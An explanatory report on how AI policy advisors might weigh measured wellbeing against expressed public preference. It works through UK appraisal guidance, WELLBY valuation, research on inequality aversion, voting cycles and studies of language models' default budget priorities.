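# When AI policy advisors should follow measured wellbeing and when expressed public preference

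## The question and the terms it needs

An AI policy advisor is an AI system that analyses or recommends policy options for officials who keep the power to decide. Economists, statisticians and civil servants have long done this work. *A Mixed-Methods Study of Policymakers' Adoption of AI* reports that policymakers now give part of it to commercial language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, because these models condense large amounts of information quickly.

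Such a system can rank options by its estimate of how much each would improve people's lives, or by which ones people want. When the two rankings differ, the advisor, or whoever instructs it, needs a way to decide which counts for more. This is a question about values as much as about software, and it is hard to discuss without first defining the advisor's job and what each ranking measures.

### Estimating, recommending and deciding

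*The Green Book* (2026), the UK government's guidance to officials on appraisal, separates the stages of policy advice. Appraisal means assessing the costs, benefits and risks of different options before anyone approves one. Officials first establish what the government wants to achieve. They then draw up a long list of options, cut it to a shortlist, and estimate the costs and benefits of the remaining options. Finally, they identify one preferred option and present it, with the details of the appraisal, to politicians or other decision makers. The guidance does not determine objectives or policy decisions.

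An AI system could take on three different roles in a process like this:

- **Supplying estimates.** The system reports what each option would probably do and how many people support it, and stops there.
- **Recommending.** The system names one option as the best.
- **Deciding.** The system commits the money or changes the rule.

An AI policy advisor, as defined above, does only the first two. IE University's *Better Policymaking in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* similarly distinguishes systems that classify, predict or recommend from newer "agentic" ones, which can plan, decide and act over several steps without waiting for a prompt. An agentic system that pays out grants on its own authority is a decider, even if the ministry calls it an assistant.

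An AI system can report estimates of wellbeing and preference side by side without resolving a conflict between them. To recommend one option, it has to give each estimate some weight, even if nobody wrote the weight down. The UK government expects human officials to use judgement at this step too. They rank the shortlist by summary measures such as the ratio of benefits to costs, but before choosing they must also consider risks, the cost to the public sector, benefits that can't be expressed in money, and how gains and losses fall on different groups and places.

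In practice the roles overlap. Whoever cuts the long list removes options that the minister will never see, and an official who approves every recommendation unread has in effect given up the decision. None of the three roles captures the human exchange between adviser and decision maker. *Design Principles for an AI Policy Analyst* identifies this exchange as a core limit on automating the job, since it gives policy analysis a purpose beyond the synthesis of evidence. The paper proposes that human analysts use AI to extend their own work.

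### Wellbeing, preference and legitimacy

*Measured wellbeing* means survey measures of how well people's lives are going, and estimates of policy effects based on those measures. The most important survey measure here is *life satisfaction*, a person's answer, from 0 to 10, when asked how satisfied they are with their life nowadays. British officials have Treasury guidance on the subject, *Wellbeing guidance for appraisal* by MacLennan, Stead and Little, and a standard unit, the WELLBY. HACT's *Measuring life satisfaction* explains that one WELLBY is a one-point change in life satisfaction for one year. Surveys record how satisfied people are now, but the effect of an untried policy has to be forecast, and the forecast can be wrong even when the survey is sound.

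*Expressed preference* is what people say they want from policy, by vote, poll, consultation or deliberation. A *predicted preference* is a model's estimate of what a person or group would say they want, made without asking them. A *deliberated preference* is what people say they want after receiving information and discussing the matter with others. A telephone poll, a model's forecast of that poll and a citizens' assembly could give three different figures for the same town on the same question, so it matters which one an advisor means when it reports that "the public" supports something.

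*Legitimacy*, in the normative sense used here, is a government's right to make a decision and have people accept it as binding, even if they disagree with it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) contrasts this with a descriptive sense that goes back to the sociologist Max Weber, in which a regime is legitimate when the people under it believe that it is. Surveys and experiments can measure only how far people regard a decision or a procedure as rightful, which this report calls *perceived legitimacy*. A government can be legitimate without being perceived as legitimate, and vice versa.

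Philosophers disagree about what gives a government the right to make a decision. Some look only at the procedure behind the decision, while others also consider the quality of the result. Many separate legitimacy from justice. John Rawls held that institutions can be unjust and still legitimate. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Philip Pettit also allows the reverse, that a state can be illegitimate because it imposes a just social order in an inappropriate way. If something like Pettit's view is right, a ministry could choose the policy that does the most good and still have had no right to choose it the way it did.

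### An example: therapy or a rebate

The following case is invented. A ministry has £10 million and can fund one of two programmes, each of which costs the whole sum.

Programme A gives therapy to 4,000 people with depression. It raises their life satisfaction by 0.8 points for a year.

Programme B pays a £10 rebate to each of a million residents. It raises their life satisfaction by 0.001 points for a year.

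In a poll, 65% of respondents prefer B and 35% prefer A.

An AI advisor that only supplied estimates would give the minister these figures and explain how uncertain they are, but one asked for a recommendation would have to choose A or B.

### What an AI advisor adds to an old dispute

People argued about whether rulers should follow expert judgement or voters' wishes long before there were computers. In 1774 Edmund Burke told the electors of Bristol that a representative who gives up his own judgement to their opinion betrays them. Political theorists call Burke's kind of representative a *trustee*, who does what he or she judges to be in constituents' interest, and the opposite kind a *delegate*, who does what constituents say they want. The dispute has also produced two terms of criticism. *Technocracy* is rule by experts on questions that others think the public should settle, and *paternalism*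 is overriding or steering a person's choices for that person's own good. Both criticisms apply to a human economist in a ministry as much as to an AI advisor.

AI makes evidence about public preference and wellbeing easier to produce. RAND's *Could AI Help Improve How Public Policy Is Made?* (2025) describes systems that help generate and evaluate policy options and show promise in summarising feedback from large numbers of people, including open public comments. The pilot was very small, and RAND rated its outputs as a better start for a discussion than a blank page, which is a modest standard. A single model can also estimate both preference and wellbeing. In *From Delegates to Trustees*, Fulay, Zhu and colleagues (2025) gave language models the biographies of a hundred fictional voters and a list of policy proposals. For each voter and proposal, the model first predicted a yes or no vote.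 Under separate instructions, it then scored how well off each outcome would leave that voter, in the short term and over as long as thirty years. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, had written the biographies, so there were no real people to check either figure against. The experiment shows that a model can easily produce both numbers, but not whether they are accurate.

Rough estimates look more attractive when compared with how some policy is made without them. In *How AI can transform policymaking*, Gilbert (2026) recalls that while working in the British government she more than once watched four men in a Downing Street room settle a policy overnight, ready to announce in the morning. She also describes an April 2022 directive in which the Ministry of Justice told prison staff to stop calling prisoners "residents". Government sources argued that soft language had damaged public confidence, but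 Gilbert could find no poll that asked the public about it. She also suspects that nobody involved had read the sixty years of research on how labels affect people who have offended, though she adds that no clean causal study shows that the word "resident" reduces reoffending. An advisor that supplied even rough estimates of what the public wanted and how the label affected prisoners would have given the ministry something to test its decision against.

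AI can also increase the scale of an advisor's influence. A model with unusual priorities can push every office that uses it in the same direction, whereas an economist with the same priorities influences one department. Frazier and Reddie (2026), in *The Government Is Choosing AI Models. Who Chooses Their Values?*, note that US state governments already use AI assistants for tasks such as summarising bills. They worry that officials who use a model for months will absorb its assumptions and ways of framing problems, so that many small decisions add up to a large shift in policy. This concerns them more than any single dramatic piece of advice.

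This matters more because the priorities are not open to inspection. According to Frazier and Reddie, a few engineers at a handful of companies shape how a model tends to respond through an informal, still-changing process of choosing training data, training methods and company rules. No law in the United States requires the companies to disclose those choices. Federal agencies have orders to buy models that are truth-seeking and ideologically neutral, but they have no standard way to check for either.

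An experiment on social budgets illustrates how much can depend on the choice of model. Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *Social Policy of Large Language Models*, told four models to act as public policy experts and divide the social budgets of Spain and Germany among twelve areas of spending. The instructions gave the size of each budget and described each country's main problems, but included no rule for weighing one need against another. For Spain, GPT-4o gave pensions and older people 7.9% of the money on average, while Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 gave them 25.6%, a difference of about $69 billion on a budget of $390 billion. Claude's figure stayed between 24% and 26% in six repeated runs, so random variation between runs does not explain the difference.

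All four models gave pensions far less than their typical 40% to 45% share of social spending in Europe. This does not prove the models wrong, because real budgets reflect decades of promises to people who paid contributions, and may not be the best for wellbeing or what voters would choose today. The models were also already old at the time of the experiment. The differences between the models are more informative. If a ministry had asked for a recommendation without supplying weights, it would still have received weights, and they would have depended on which company's model it had bought.

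Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard*, found default priorities in a more artificial setting. They had twenty models hand out tasks, one at a time, to twelve recipients of unequal ability. Giving the work to the ablest recipients raised the group's output, while spreading it around made the shares more equal. All twenty models distributed the tasks less equally than a random draw, and Shi and colleagues conclude that most models put efficiency ahead of equality. The evidence for a firm preference is limited, since even the most efficient model achieved little more than half the return of a simple rule that favoured the best performers. The recipients were also smaller language models, and their "welfare" was a count of tasks received, so we can infer little from the result about how a model would treat patients or taxpayers. But the balance between efficiency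 and equality shifted easily, and that finding does carry over. Capping the length of the model's answers, which an office might do just to save money, made the allocations less equal, and threats or temptations in the instructions made them more equal.

Officials may not notice such influence. Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán point to experiments by Fisher and colleagues (2024), in which people divided a budget among four areas of government before and after talking to a politically slanted model. People shifted their allocations towards the model's slant regardless of their own politics, and largely without realising it.

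### Three broad answers

One answer is that the advisor should **follow wellbeing**. On this view, the purpose of policy is to make people's lives go better, and the advisor should recommend whichever option it estimates will do this best. LSE's *Placing wellbeing at the centre of government decision making* describes a research project that assesses the value for money of major UK policies in this way, defining value as citizens' wellbeing and measuring it by their self-reported life satisfaction. Such an advisor would rank the therapy programme and the rebate by their estimated effects on wellbeing. It might mention the poll as a warning about how the public will receive the announcement, but the poll would not change the ranking.

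Another view is that the advisor should **follow preference** and recommend what people say they want, which in the example is the rebate. It can still publish the wellbeing estimates for citizens to use or ignore. People who hold this view may disagree about which preference counts. A poll taken this week, an election result and the conclusion of a citizens' assembly are all expressed preferences, and they may be for different programmes.

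The remaining answer is to **give measured wellbeing and public preference different jobs**, which can be done in more than one way. *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies* divides the work by subject. It gives public preferences an important part in determining policy on questions where there is reasonable philosophical disagreement, once people have formed those preferences with as little bias and prejudice as possible. Where several ethical perspectives robustly agree, it holds that public preferences should not prevail, however widespread they are.

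The work can also be divided by stage. The public chooses the aims through the politicians it elects, and the estimates are then used to rank the ways of reaching them. The UK government's appraisal process comes close to this. It defines a proposal's social value by everything that affects the wellbeing of UK residents, but only after the government has set the objectives, and an option that fails to meet them cannot count as value for money. A ministry would therefore drop the therapy programme from its long list if its aim were to ease household bills, or the rebate if its aim were to reduce depression, before anyone compared life satisfaction.

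## How wellbeing is measured and turned into a score for policies

In the example of the therapy programme and the rebate, the effects on life satisfaction were given. A real ministry would have to estimate those effects from survey data, decide how long they last, add them up over everyone affected and, usually, convert the total to pounds. An AI advisor that ranks policies by wellbeing has to take the same steps, and each one involves assumptions that can change the ranking.

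### From survey answers to the effect of a policy

Britain's Office for National Statistics (ONS) has asked people about their personal wellbeing since April 2011. Its Annual Population Survey puts four questions to about 300,000 people a year, who answer each on a scale from 0 ("not at all") to 10 ("completely"):

- how satisfied they are with their life nowadays
- how far they feel that what they do in life is worthwhile
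- how happy they felt yesterday
- how anxious they felt yesterday

The UK's national wellbeing figures change slowly. According to ONS's *Beyond GDP insights, UK measures of National Well-being* (2026), 4.9% of adults reported low life satisfaction in the last three months of 2025 and 23.6% reported high anxiety. Neither figure showed a real change from a year earlier.

Policy analysts mostly measure wellbeing by life satisfaction. MacLennan and colleagues prefer it because many studies already use it, which makes effects easy to compare, and because it combines people's feelings with their judgement of how well their life meets their goals. Whether it is what governments should care about is a separate dispute. Life satisfaction measures brief pleasures poorly, since a trip to the cinema can make someone happy for an evening without changing their view of their life as a whole.

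People also answer differently by telephone than face to face, and a series of questions about a subject such as debt can affect the answer that follows. The survey leaves out some people, including those in prisons and care homes. Children are a larger gap. Bahl (2025), in *How do you measure a child's wellbeing?*, notes that the life satisfaction question does not suit children under 10, who make up about 11% of the UK population. She describes a proposal by Isaac Parkes, a researcher at the London School of Economics, to estimate younger children's wellbeing from measures of happiness or behaviour and give each point the same value as an adult's. For babies and pre-school children, health measures may remain the only option.

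Researchers estimate a policy's effect by comparing the life satisfaction of people who did and did not experience the policy, or something like it. They don't ask people how much the policy improved their lives, because the question itself makes the policy seem more important than it otherwise would. MacLennan and colleagues trust randomised trials most, followed by events that happen to resemble a trial, such as lottery wins. They have much less trust in a single survey that compares, for example, volunteers with everyone else, since cheerful people may be more likely to volunteer. Few trials have measured wellbeing, so analysts often have to rely on weaker evidence.

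The effect of unemployment on wellbeing is one of the better documented. In British data from Clark and colleagues (2018), cited by MacLennan and colleagues, unemployed people score 0.46 points lower than people in work (margin of error 0.38 to 0.53), not counting the effect of lost income. Studies that follow the same people over time and studies of plant closures also find large effects, so the gap is unlikely to exist only because unhappy people lose their jobs more often. The evidence on loneliness is weaker. People who are "hardly ever" lonely score about 0.7 points higher than people who are "occasionally" lonely, but nobody has established how much of that gap loneliness causes.

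A trial could plausibly measure the therapy programme's effect of 0.8 points, but no survey could detect the rebate's effect of 0.001 points. Suppose half of the 300,000 people in the Annual Population Survey had received the rebate and half had not, and individual answers had a standard deviation of two points. The margin of error on the difference between the groups would be about 0.014 points either way, fourteen times the effect. The ministry would have to calculate the rebate's effect from research on income in general. That research may overstate the effect, because part of the satisfaction people get from a rise in income comes from doing better than others, which a rebate for everyone would not provide.

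### Adding up the points

Once analysts have an effect, they multiply it by the number of people affected and by the time it lasts:

WELLBYs = number of people × average change in life satisfaction × duration in years

For the two programmes, each costing £10 million, this gives:

| | Therapy | Rebate |
|---|---|---|
| People reached | 4,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Change in life satisfaction | 0.8 | 0.001 |
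| Duration | 1 year | 1 year |
| WELLBYs | 3,200 | 1,000 |
| Cost per WELLBY | £3,125 | £10,000 |

The therapy programme scores more than three times as high as the rebate, but this result depends heavily on how long the effect of therapy lasts. If the full effect lasted only three months, the programme would produce 800 WELLBYs, fewer than the rebate. The two programmes score the same if the effect lasts three and three-quarter months. The UK government calls this kind of break-even figure a *switching value*, and asks officials to calculate switching values for their preferred option.

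Duration is hard to estimate because people get used to many changes in their lives, which psychologists call *adaptation*. MacLennan and colleagues cite research in which the boost to wellbeing from a promotion, marriage or income beyond basic needs shrinks with time. People do not seem to adapt to noise or bad working conditions, and they stay less satisfied for as long as they are unemployed. The guidance also cites evidence that cognitive behavioural therapy, a common talking treatment, has lasting effects on people with mild to moderate depression. Lasting effects would favour the therapy programme, because a one-year count would leave out some of its benefit.

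When an effect fades over several years, analysts estimate each year separately and add them up. They also discount later years, which means counting a future benefit for slightly less than a present one. The 2021 guidance set the rate for wellbeing at 1.5% a year for the first thirty years, though the government has since re-examined its rates in HM Treasury's *Green Book Discount Rate Review*. If the therapy effect were 0.8 points in the first year, 0.4 in the second and 0.2 in the third, the total at 1.5% would be:

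4,000 × (0.8 + 0.4/1.015 + 0.2/1.015²) ≈ 5,550 WELLBYs

Discounting reduces the undiscounted total of 5,600 WELLBYs by only about 50, far less than the second and third years add to it.

How many people to count is also debatable. MacLennan and colleagues cite Australian research in which, when one person's mental health improved, their family benefited about 15% as much. If each of the 4,000 patients had one relative who benefited to that extent, the one-year total would rise by 480 WELLBYs. In their own example of a youth programme, however, they describe the benefit to families but leave it out of the calculation, because they had no British evidence for that kind of programme.

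### Where the price of a WELLBY comes from

When two programmes affect only wellbeing, comparing their cost per WELLBY is enough. But most policies also save time, prevent crime or raise output, and officials usually value those benefits in pounds. To include wellbeing in the total, they need to value it in pounds too. The guidance sets a value of £13,000 per WELLBY in 2019 prices, with a range from £10,000 to £16,000. MacLennan and colleagues derive this value in two ways.

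The lower figure is based on the value the government already puts on health, measured in *quality-adjusted life years*, or QALYs. One QALY is a year in full health, which the government valued at £60,000 in 2014 prices, or £70,158 in 2019 prices. People with no health problems report a life satisfaction of about 8 on average. MacLennan and colleagues assume that a state as bad as death, which is worth zero QALYs, corresponds to a score of 1. A QALY then equals seven points of life satisfaction for a year, so one point for a year is worth £70,158 divided by seven, or £10,023.

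The score of 1 is partly guesswork. In a small British study, Peasgood and colleagues (2018) estimated that people become indifferent to living at a score of about 2. MacLennan and colleagues chose 1 because far more people report scores of 2 or below than take their own lives. The price would have been £11,693 with a score of 2 and £8,770 with a score of 0.

The higher figure comes from the relationship between income and life satisfaction. Fujiwara (2021) estimated that life satisfaction rises with the natural logarithm of income, with a coefficient of 1.96 when converted to the 0 to 10 scale. An extra £1 therefore raises life satisfaction by 1.96 divided by the person's income, so it adds less the more someone already has. At 2019 average earnings of £30,673, one point of life satisfaction for a year is worth £30,673 divided by 1.96, or £15,649. MacLennan and colleagues rounded the two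 results to £10,000 and £16,000 and took the midpoint.

With the same coefficient, £10 would add only about 0.00064 points for a person on average earnings, so the rebate in the invented example would produce about 640 WELLBYs instead of 1,000 if it went to a million such people.

Analysts update the price each year for inflation and growth in national income per head. Bahl gives the updated value as £15,920 in 2024 prices. The price is the same for rich and poor, which MacLennan and colleagues justify on grounds of equity. A point lost counts as much as a point gained.

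At £13,000 per WELLBY, the therapy programme's benefits are worth £41.6 million and the rebate's £13 million. At the bottom of the range, the rebate's benefits are worth £10 million, exactly what it costs. Changing the price multiplies both totals by the same factor, so it can't change which programme ranks higher, but it can change whether the rebate is worth paying. It also affects how either programme compares with, say, a bypass whose main benefit is shorter journeys.

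The lower price for a WELLBY rests on a kind of stated preference, because the government bases the value of a QALY on surveys that ask people what they would pay for better health. Such surveys can give quite different answers from wellbeing data. MacLennan and colleagues compare the two for flooding. They use a study for the water company Anglian Water, in which Fujiwara and colleagues (2018) matched ONS survey answers to records of actual floods. Priced in WELLBYs, a sewer flood inside the home did £145,220 of harm per property. The figure was £101,500 when based on a survey that asked people what it was worth to reduce the risk of such a flood. The survey figure was also lower for the two other kinds of flood compared. One likely reason is that the survey described a hypothetical risk, while the wellbeing data came from people whose homes had flooded. Fujiwara and colleagues acknowledge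 that the flooded households may have differed from the others in ways their data did not capture.

### How much governments use it

The February 2026 edition of the Green Book is much shorter than the previous one but still accepts wellbeing valuation as a way to price things that have no market. It defines the WELLBY and refers readers to the 2021 guidance for its value. Officials still start from market prices where reliable ones exist. The UK government also tells them not to reject a proposal merely because its benefit-cost ratio is below some threshold, and not to use such ratios to compare proposals with different objectives.

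On 23 June 2026, Peter Lamb, a Labour MP, asked the then Chancellor, Rachel Reeves, whether she planned to update the 2021 wellbeing guidance (Hansard, *Parliamentary Debates*, 2026). She replied that the new Green Book reaffirmed the importance of considering wellbeing, then described her changes to help projects outside London and the south-east. Lamb argued that expensive projects often do little for wellbeing while much cheaper ones can do a great deal, and asked for a meeting. Reeves promised him one with a minister to discuss further improvements to the Green Book, but did not commit to revising the wellbeing guidance.

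It is less clear how often officials apply the method. In the written answer *Fiscal Policy* (2025), the Treasury minister James Murray told Parliament that his department uses wellbeing metrics when developing policy, but he gave no examples. In an exchange published by the transcript service Westminster Brief, an MP complained to a health minister that departments used the Green Book's wellbeing indicators "sporadically at best".

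Scotland has taken a broader approach. MacLennan and colleagues wrote in 2021 that the Scottish Government treats its National Performance Framework as a wellbeing framework, with eleven national outcomes that include health, poverty, culture and human rights. A list like this can guide a budget, but it does not produce a single score, so ministers have to decide for themselves how to weigh a gain in one outcome against a loss in another. The Scottish Government has adopted the Green Book for individual spending proposals, and this was still the case in February 2026.

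### Whether the points mean the same thing

Adding up WELLBYs requires assuming that a move from 3 to 4 is worth as much as a move from 7 to 8, and that a one-point change is worth the same to everybody. MacLennan and colleagues acknowledge both assumptions.

Some differences in how people use the scale don't distort measurements of change. If one of two equally contented neighbours always answers a point lower, the difference cancels out when researchers measure how much each neighbour's score changes. But measurements are distorted if the neighbours space the points differently, so that the same improvement raises one score by two points and the other by one. They are also distorted if people shift their standards. A patient who expects more from life after therapy might give the same 6 as before, even though things have improved.

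Frijters and Krekel (2021), whose handbook on wellbeing policy supplied the method behind the lower WELLBY price, defend treating the steps on the life satisfaction scale as equal. Cooper, Fredrich and colleagues (2025) summarise that defence as three arguments in *Individual utilities of life satisfaction reveal inequality aversion unrelated to political alignment*. First, people who are given a scale with evenly spaced numbers tend to treat the steps as even. Second, when researchers predict life satisfaction from people's circumstances, their errors are about the same size all along the scale, whereas uneven steps should produce uneven errors. Third, people can guess other people's scores reasonably well, which would be difficult if everyone used the numbers in their own way.

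Cooper and colleagues reply that these arguments show at most that people *perceive* the steps as equal. Someone can agree that the distance from 2 to 4 is the same as the distance from 6 to 8, and still think it far more important to lift a person from 2 to 4. Importance in this sense is called *utility*, the quantity that a person's choices aim to increase. Earlier work by Peasgood and colleagues gives the reply some support. They asked people how many years of life they would give up for a better life, and found that points low on the scale mattered somewhat more than points higher up.

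The reply is persuasive about equal steps, but it does little to answer the third argument, which is about whether people share a scale. Cooper and colleagues' survey results fit that argument fairly well. When participants rated five imaginary lives, the median scores were an evenly spaced 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2, as the researchers had expected. But medians can hide a lot of disagreement, and about 5% of participants ranked some of the lives in a different order.

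### An experiment with gambles over lives

Cooper and colleagues then measured how much each step matters to people. In April 2025 they recruited 300 people online, with quotas to match the UK population by age, sex and party support, and kept 297 responses. The five imaginary lives differed in work, relationships and physical fitness. They ranged from someone with a job they loved, a close family and daily sport to someone too ill to work, always lonely and often struggling to pay the bills.

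Participants then chose between certain outcomes and gambles. In the personal choices, which were set in a medical context, they could keep a middling life for certain or take a chance on a better one at the risk of a worse one or, in some cases, death. In the other choices, they acted as policymakers and picked between a policy that gave everyone the same life and one that left some people better off and others worse off. The policy would affect them too, but they did not know which group they would be in. This setup follows a thought experiment associated with John Rawls, in which people judge a society without knowing their own place in it.

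Each gamble began with an even chance of the worse outcome. If a participant refused, the odds of the worse outcome fell to 1 in 5, then 1 in 10, and so on down to one in a million. The researchers took the point of indifference to lie between the last odds refused and the first accepted. At that point, where *p* is the chance of the worse life and *U* stands for utility:

U(sure life) = p × U(worse life) + (1 − p) × U(better life)

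The step down from the sure life therefore matters (1 − p)/p times as much as the step up. Somebody who refuses an even chance of the worse life but accepts a 1 in 5 chance has an estimated *p* of about 0.32, which gives the step down a weight of about 2.2. That was the median weight for personal gambles around the middle life, rated 6. When the same participants chose for society, the median was 6.1. These figures are coarse because the survey offered only eight odds, but the gap is large.

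Excluding gambles that involved death, 79% of participants were averse to personal risk and 87% were averse to inequality in society. Nearly three-quarters were more averse to inequality than to personal risk. Aversion to inequality was not significantly correlated with political attitudes on a left-right scale (−0.05). The sample was large enough to rule out a strong correlation but not a weak one, and it included too few supporters of the smaller parties to say much about each group.

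Cooper and colleagues then applied these results to the country as a whole. The UK's mean life satisfaction was 7.45. They asked what uniform level, if everyone had it, would be as good as the actual spread of scores. If every point mattered equally, the answer would be 7.45. The participants' choices gave lower figures:

| Choices used | Uniform level as good as the actual spread | Gap from the mean |
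|---|---|---|
| Personal risk, average curve | 6.99 | 0.46 |
| Personal risk, median curve | 6.80 | 0.65 |
| Inequality in society, average curve | 6.53 | 0.92 |
| Inequality in society, median curve | 5.69 | 1.76 |

A *curve* here shows the utility that participants attached to each level of life satisfaction. The average curve reflects how strongly each participant felt, after rescaling to give everyone equal influence. The median curve represents the typical participant. By the lowest estimate, this participant would accept an average loss of almost 1.8 points in exchange for everyone having the same life satisfaction.

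The direction of this result is more certain than its size. People tend to treat tiny probabilities as larger than they are, which would make them look more cautious than their values warrant. Cooper and colleagues corrected for this with estimates from earlier research, and the gaps shrank to between 0.30 and 0.74 points. With the most extreme correction, no gap was larger than 0.36 points. Both corrections are extrapolations, because nobody has measured how people weigh probabilities below 1%. Participants also made hypothetical choices about lives described in a few sentences, and some said they lacked the context to decide or disliked choosing for others.

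### The choice about distribution

A WELLBY total counts each point equally, wherever on the scale it falls. This is the position of Jeremy Bentham, the eighteenth-century utilitarian who thought the total amount of good was what mattered. A Rawlsian rule, at the other extreme, counts only the wellbeing of the people who are worst off. Many positions lie between the two, and people who hold different positions can disagree about which policy is better even when they accept the same survey data.

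Suppose one policy raises the life satisfaction of 1,000 people from 8 to 9.2 for a year, and another raises that of 1,000 people from 3 to 4 for a year. The first produces 1,200 WELLBYs and the second 1,000, so a plain sum favours the first. If the advisor instead adds up the square roots of people's scores, which gives more weight to gains by people with low scores, the first policy's gain is about 205 and the second's is about 268, so the second comes out ahead. More life satisfaction surveys couldn't show which method is right, because both methods use the same scores.

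The UK government's Green Book allows officials to give more weight to a pound that goes to a poorer household, using the formula (national median income ÷ the group's median income)^1.3. A pound for a group on half the national median income counts as about £2.46. Officials must show the results with and without the weights. The 2021 wellbeing guidance has no equivalent for life satisfaction, so a one-point gain counts the same for someone at 3 as for someone at 8.

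Cooper and colleagues' curves could supply the missing weights, but using them would require a further judgement about whether the participants' caution is a bias, which an advisor should correct for, or a considered view about fairness, which it should respect. Cooper and colleagues warn that this decision would drastically affect what an AI system recommends, and they argue that no system that relies on such figures should operate without human supervision. The curves also record what people said they would choose, so a wellbeing score that used them would contain an expressed preference about how wellbeing should be shared.

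This choice matters little when comparing the therapy programme with the rebate. People with depression probably start lower on the scale than the average resident, so giving extra weight to low scores would widen the therapy programme's lead. An advisor can check this by calculating the ranking under several sets of weights. If the order changes, the advisor can tell officials which view of fairness favours which policy.

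## What people say they want, and why it can differ from measured wellbeing

In the invented example, 65% of respondents prefer the rebate, although the therapy programme produces more than three times as many WELLBYs. The poll may have used misleading wording or an unrepresentative sample, or respondents may have misunderstood the programmes. They may also have understood both and wanted something that life satisfaction does not measure. How much weight the 65% deserves depends partly on which explanation is true.

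### How people express preferences

A vote is the most official form of expressed preference and can bind a government, but it records only a choice between the options on the ballot paper. At a general election, someone who votes for a party because of its tax plans may dislike its housing plans, and the result won't show it. A referendum covers a single question, but a voter with a slight preference still counts as much as one whose livelihood depends on the outcome. Neither records the views of people who don't vote.

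Pollsters can reach some of those people and ask how strongly they feel. But many respondents have never thought about the question before, so the wording can sway them. In the US General Social Survey, far more people say the government spends too little on "assistance to the poor" than on "welfare".

*Willingness to pay* is the most money a person would give up to get something. It measures strength of feeling but favours the rich. Suppose a new park would raise two people's life satisfaction by 0.01 points each for a year, and one earns £20,000 and the other £80,000. The relationship between income and life satisfaction in the Treasury's wellbeing guidance implies that the park is worth about £102 to the first person and £408 to the second. An advisor that added up these sums would give the richer person's gain four times the weight of the poorer person's equal gain.

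People tend to reply to consultations when they, their employers or their campaign groups care enough about the proposal. In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission received more than 22 million comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality rules, which stopped internet providers from favouring some websites over others. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million of the comments were fake. The number of replies for and against a proposal is therefore poor evidence of public opinion. A single reply can still be valuable, for example if a wheelchair user notices that a planned crossing has no ramp.

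Deliberated judgements usually come from groups of a few dozen to a few hundred people, and AI systems can help run the discussions. These judgements are better informed than poll answers, so they may differ from the views of people who didn't take part.

With any of these methods, it matters whether people say what they want for themselves or what they think the government should do. A commuter may want to drive into the city for free and still think the city should charge drivers, including her. In the therapy example, an advisor shouldn't treat an answer to "Would you like a £10 rebate?" as an answer to "Which programme should the ministry fund?"

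People give different answers when they choose for someone else. Adler, Dolan and colleagues (2021), in *Better the devil you know*, asked about 4,000 people in the UK and the US to choose between a happy life in poor physical health and an unhappy life in excellent health. Respondents chose the happy life about half the time overall, but somewhat more often for a friend than for themselves.

### Why a majority and a total can disagree

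A majority can prefer the option with the lower wellbeing score without anyone making a mistake. Suppose all one million residents in the example knew exactly how each programme would affect them, and voted for whichever raised their own life satisfaction more. The 4,000 patients would vote for therapy and the other 996,000 residents for the rebate, which would win with 99.6% of the vote. The therapy programme would still produce more WELLBYs, because the size of each person's gain affects the WELLBY total but not the vote count.

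The poll in the example was much closer than that. If it was representative, about 350,000 residents prefer the therapy programme, and at most 4,000 of them would receive therapy from it. Nearly all its supporters must have a reason other than receiving therapy now, such as concern for people with depression or the thought that they might need treatment themselves one day.

Majority preferences have another problem when there are more than two options. Suppose the ministry could also build playgrounds, and three voters rank the options like this:

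| Voter | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asha | Therapy | Rebate | Playgrounds |
| Ben | Rebate | Playgrounds | Therapy |
| Carla | Playgrounds | Therapy | Rebate |

Asha and Carla prefer therapy to the rebate. Asha and Ben prefer the rebate to playgrounds. Ben and Carla prefer playgrounds to therapy. Each option loses to one of the others by two votes to one, so the majority preference is circular, although each voter's own ranking is consistent. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, described this problem in the eighteenth century.

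When there is a cycle, whoever sets the order of the votes can choose the winner. If officials first put therapy against the rebate and then put the winner against playgrounds, playgrounds win. If they start with the rebate against playgrounds, therapy wins, and if they start with therapy against playgrounds, the rebate wins. An advisor that told the minister only that "most people prefer therapy to the rebate" would be telling the truth but leaving out that most people also prefer playgrounds to therapy. It could avoid this omission by collecting full rankings and checking every pair.

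WELLBY totals can't form a cycle, because they are all numbers on one scale. They have this advantage only because analysts assume one person's gain can be compared with another's.

### Do people choose what they think will make them happy?

A person can also prefer an option that would not give them the greatest wellbeing. In *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?*, Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2012) presented hypothetical choices to 2,699 people in the United States: 1,066 patients in a doctor's waiting room in Denver, 1,000 adults in a nationally representative telephone survey, and 633 students at Cornell University.

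One decision was between two jobs. The first paid $80,000 a year and allowed about 7.5 hours of sleep a night. The second paid $140,000 but had unusual hours and allowed only about 6 hours of sleep. For each decision, most respondents said which option they thought they would choose and which they thought would give them a happier life. Some versions asked about life satisfaction or everyday feelings instead of a happier life.

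Across all the decisions, people's choices matched what they expected to make them happier 83% of the time. Careless answers would have produced mismatches in both directions, but in the choice between a job with more sleep and one with more money, they mostly went one way. Among the Denver patients, 12% expected to be happier with more sleep but chose the money, while only 1% did the reverse. The figures were 7% and 1% in the telephone survey and 23% and 1% among the students.

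Students most often chose the option they expected to make them happier when the decision was trivial, and did so much less often for some important decisions. When choosing between an apple and an orange, only 5% of those who expected a difference in happiness chose the option they thought would make them less happy. When choosing between an interesting summer internship and a dull one that would help their career, 38% did, and nearly all of them chose the dull one.

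Benjamin and colleagues also asked the students how each option would affect eleven other parts of life, and estimated how well each rating predicted the students' choices when the other ratings were equal. Happiness was by far the best single predictor, but it was not the students' only aim. A one-point increase in expected happiness, on a seven-point scale, went with a 0.46-point increase in the strength of choice, on a six-point scale. The increase was 0.12 points for a sense of purpose, 0.08 for control over one's life, 0.08 for the happiness of one's family and 0.06 for social status.

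Some psychologists interpret such conflicts as mistakes. Christopher Hsee and his colleagues argue that people give too much weight to things they can easily count, such as pay, and too little to how they will feel. But only 7% of the students thought that any conflict between their answers was an error, although 23% thought they might regret one. This doesn't refute Hsee, because people are not the best judges of their own errors. Still, many students gave sensible reasons, such as sacrificing some happiness now for their family or a long-term goal.

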